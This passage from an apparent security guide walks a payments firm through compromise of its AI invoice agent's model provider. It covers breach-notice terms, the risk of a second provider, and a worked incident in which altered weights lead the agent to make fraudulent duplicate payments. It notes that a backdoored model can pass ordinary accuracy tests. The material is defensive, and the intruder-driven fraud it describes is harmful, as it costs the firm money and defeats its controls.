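- The provider tells the firm within 24 hours if it reasonably suspects unauthorised access to the weights, serving software, settings or keys behind the firm's service. The duty does not depend on injury, financial loss or proof that data left.
- The notice gives the earliest possible start time, the affected versions and regions, and whether the intruder could read, change or copy each thing. The provider corrects it as the investigation proceeds.
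- The provider preserves its logs and can identify affected answers from the firm's response identifiers.
- The same duties apply to any cloud operator or other supplier that handles the model.
- The firm may stop using the service during an incident without paying for reserved capacity.
- The provider shares an outside investigator's conclusions before asking the firm to resume.

The 24 hours start when the provider suspects a compromise, because confirming one may take weeks. A small customer may have to accept standard terms, but it can still compare providers' terms and subscribe to their security bulletins.

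### Whether a second provider helps

A second provider lets the firm switch if the first is compromised. Suppose each has a 2% chance of compromise in a year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

Now suppose both depend on the same gateway or cloud, which has a separate 1% chance of a compromise that affects them both. The chance that both are affected becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004, or about 1.04%, which is 26 times as high. All these percentages are assumptions, but they show where extra security would help most.

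| Situation | Chance that both are compromised in a year |
|---|---|
| Independent providers | 0.04% |
| Shared component with a 1% chance | 1.04% |
| Same, but each provider's own chance falls to 1% | 1.01% |
| Same, but the shared component's chance falls to 0.5% | 0.54% |

Timing makes the shared component matter even more. If each compromise lasts two weeks, two independent compromises in the same year have only about a 7.5% chance of overlapping, but a break-in at a shared gateway affects both providers at once.

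Shared components are common. The LiteLLM malware ran on the gateway itself, so it could have taken the keys to every provider a firm used. A monitoring company like Braintrust may hold keys to several providers. A firm that buys the same Claude model from Anthropic and through Amazon Bedrock has two operators but only one developer.

A second provider also gives intruders another place to read the firm's invoices. If the firm uses both every day, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 2% to almost 4%, even if the providers share no components. The firm should send the reserve provider only made-up invoices until the firm needs to switch.

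The fallback model will also behave differently under the same policies. Suppose an invoice for 9,400 euros shows the amount as "9.400", and the fallback reads it as 9 euros and 40 cents. The governance layer allows the payment because it is far below the limit. If the main model misreads one invoice in 200 and the fallback misreads one in 50, processing 200 invoices over ten working days would produce about four wrong payments on the fallback instead of one.

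The firm would have to test for such differences regularly. Suppose it runs 500 invented invoices through both models every quarter, they disagree on 3%, and each disagreement takes ten minutes to resolve. Resolving them would take ten hours a year. Paying invoices by hand for ten days would take about 33 hours, but with a 2% chance each year of having to do so, that averages about 40 minutes a year.

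For this firm, paying invoices by hand is the better fallback if its provider is compromised, though frequent ordinary outages could change that. A company with 2,000 invoices a day would need 333 hours of manual work each day, so it should keep a tested second model with its own gateway and keys.

### A notice that somebody altered the weights nine days ago

At 11:00 on a Wednesday, the provider tells the payments firm that somebody altered its model's weights on Monday of the previous week. It says it restored the original weights this morning. The agent runs only on working days, so it has run on eight days since the weights were altered, counting that Monday and today. Its daily limit is 50,000 euros, so it could have paid out at most 400,000 euros.

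| Time | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | The person on duty blocks all payments, suspends the agent's bank access and closes the connection to the provider |
| 11:15 | They confirm the notice by phone and ask whether the intruder could also read prompts |
| 11:30 | IT staff copy the logs and download the bank statement |
| 12:30 | IT staff replace the credentials |
| 13:00 | Two clerks start reviewing payments while a third pays urgent invoices by hand |

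The agent made 148 payments in that time, 20 on each of seven full days and eight on Wednesday morning. The governance layer allowed all of them, which shows only that they were within the limits. The clerks therefore compare each payment on the bank statement with the supplier's original invoice, the record of goods received and earlier payments to that supplier. They don't rely on anything the model extracted or summarised. At five minutes a payment, they finish late on Thursday morning.

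Suppose 139 payments match an invoice and a delivery, and five are for goods that haven't arrived yet. The remaining four, of 9,400 euros each, are for invoices the firm already paid in the spring. All four went to one approved supplier on different days, so even a limit of 10,000 euros per supplier per day would have allowed them. The firm has lost 37,600 euros unless it can recover the money. It calls the bank before the supplier, because a supplier involved in the fraud could move the money once warned.

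If one of the false payments falls on the first Monday, the clerks should check earlier weeks too, since the provider may have the start date wrong.

In the review, the clerks also have to look for genuine invoices that the agent ignored or underpaid. They count its supplier lookups too, because several hundred lookups for 148 invoices would suggest that the intruder was collecting the supplier list. If the agent saved notes, the firm deletes any it wrote in the past nine days so that the restored model doesn't read what the altered one wrote.

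Before the agent restarts, somebody has to show each of the following:

| Condition | Who shows it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder no longer has access | Provider | An outside investigator's conclusion |
| The weights are the original ones | Provider | A digest that matches a reference copy from before the alteration |
| The old credentials no longer work | Firm | A failed login with each one |
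| The model reads invoices correctly | Firm | Correct proposals for 100 old invoices |
| The spending limits still apply | Firm | A refused test payment above each limit |

Good results on old invoices can't replace the digest comparison, because a model with a backdoor could produce them too. If the provider can't show that it has restored the original weights, the firm should keep paying invoices by hand and look for another provider.

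One person from finance and one from security approve the restart. For the first ten working days, a person must approve any payments beyond 10,000 euros a day. If the provider has missed something and the model is still altered, it can pay out at most 100,000 euros without approval in those ten days, instead of 500,000.
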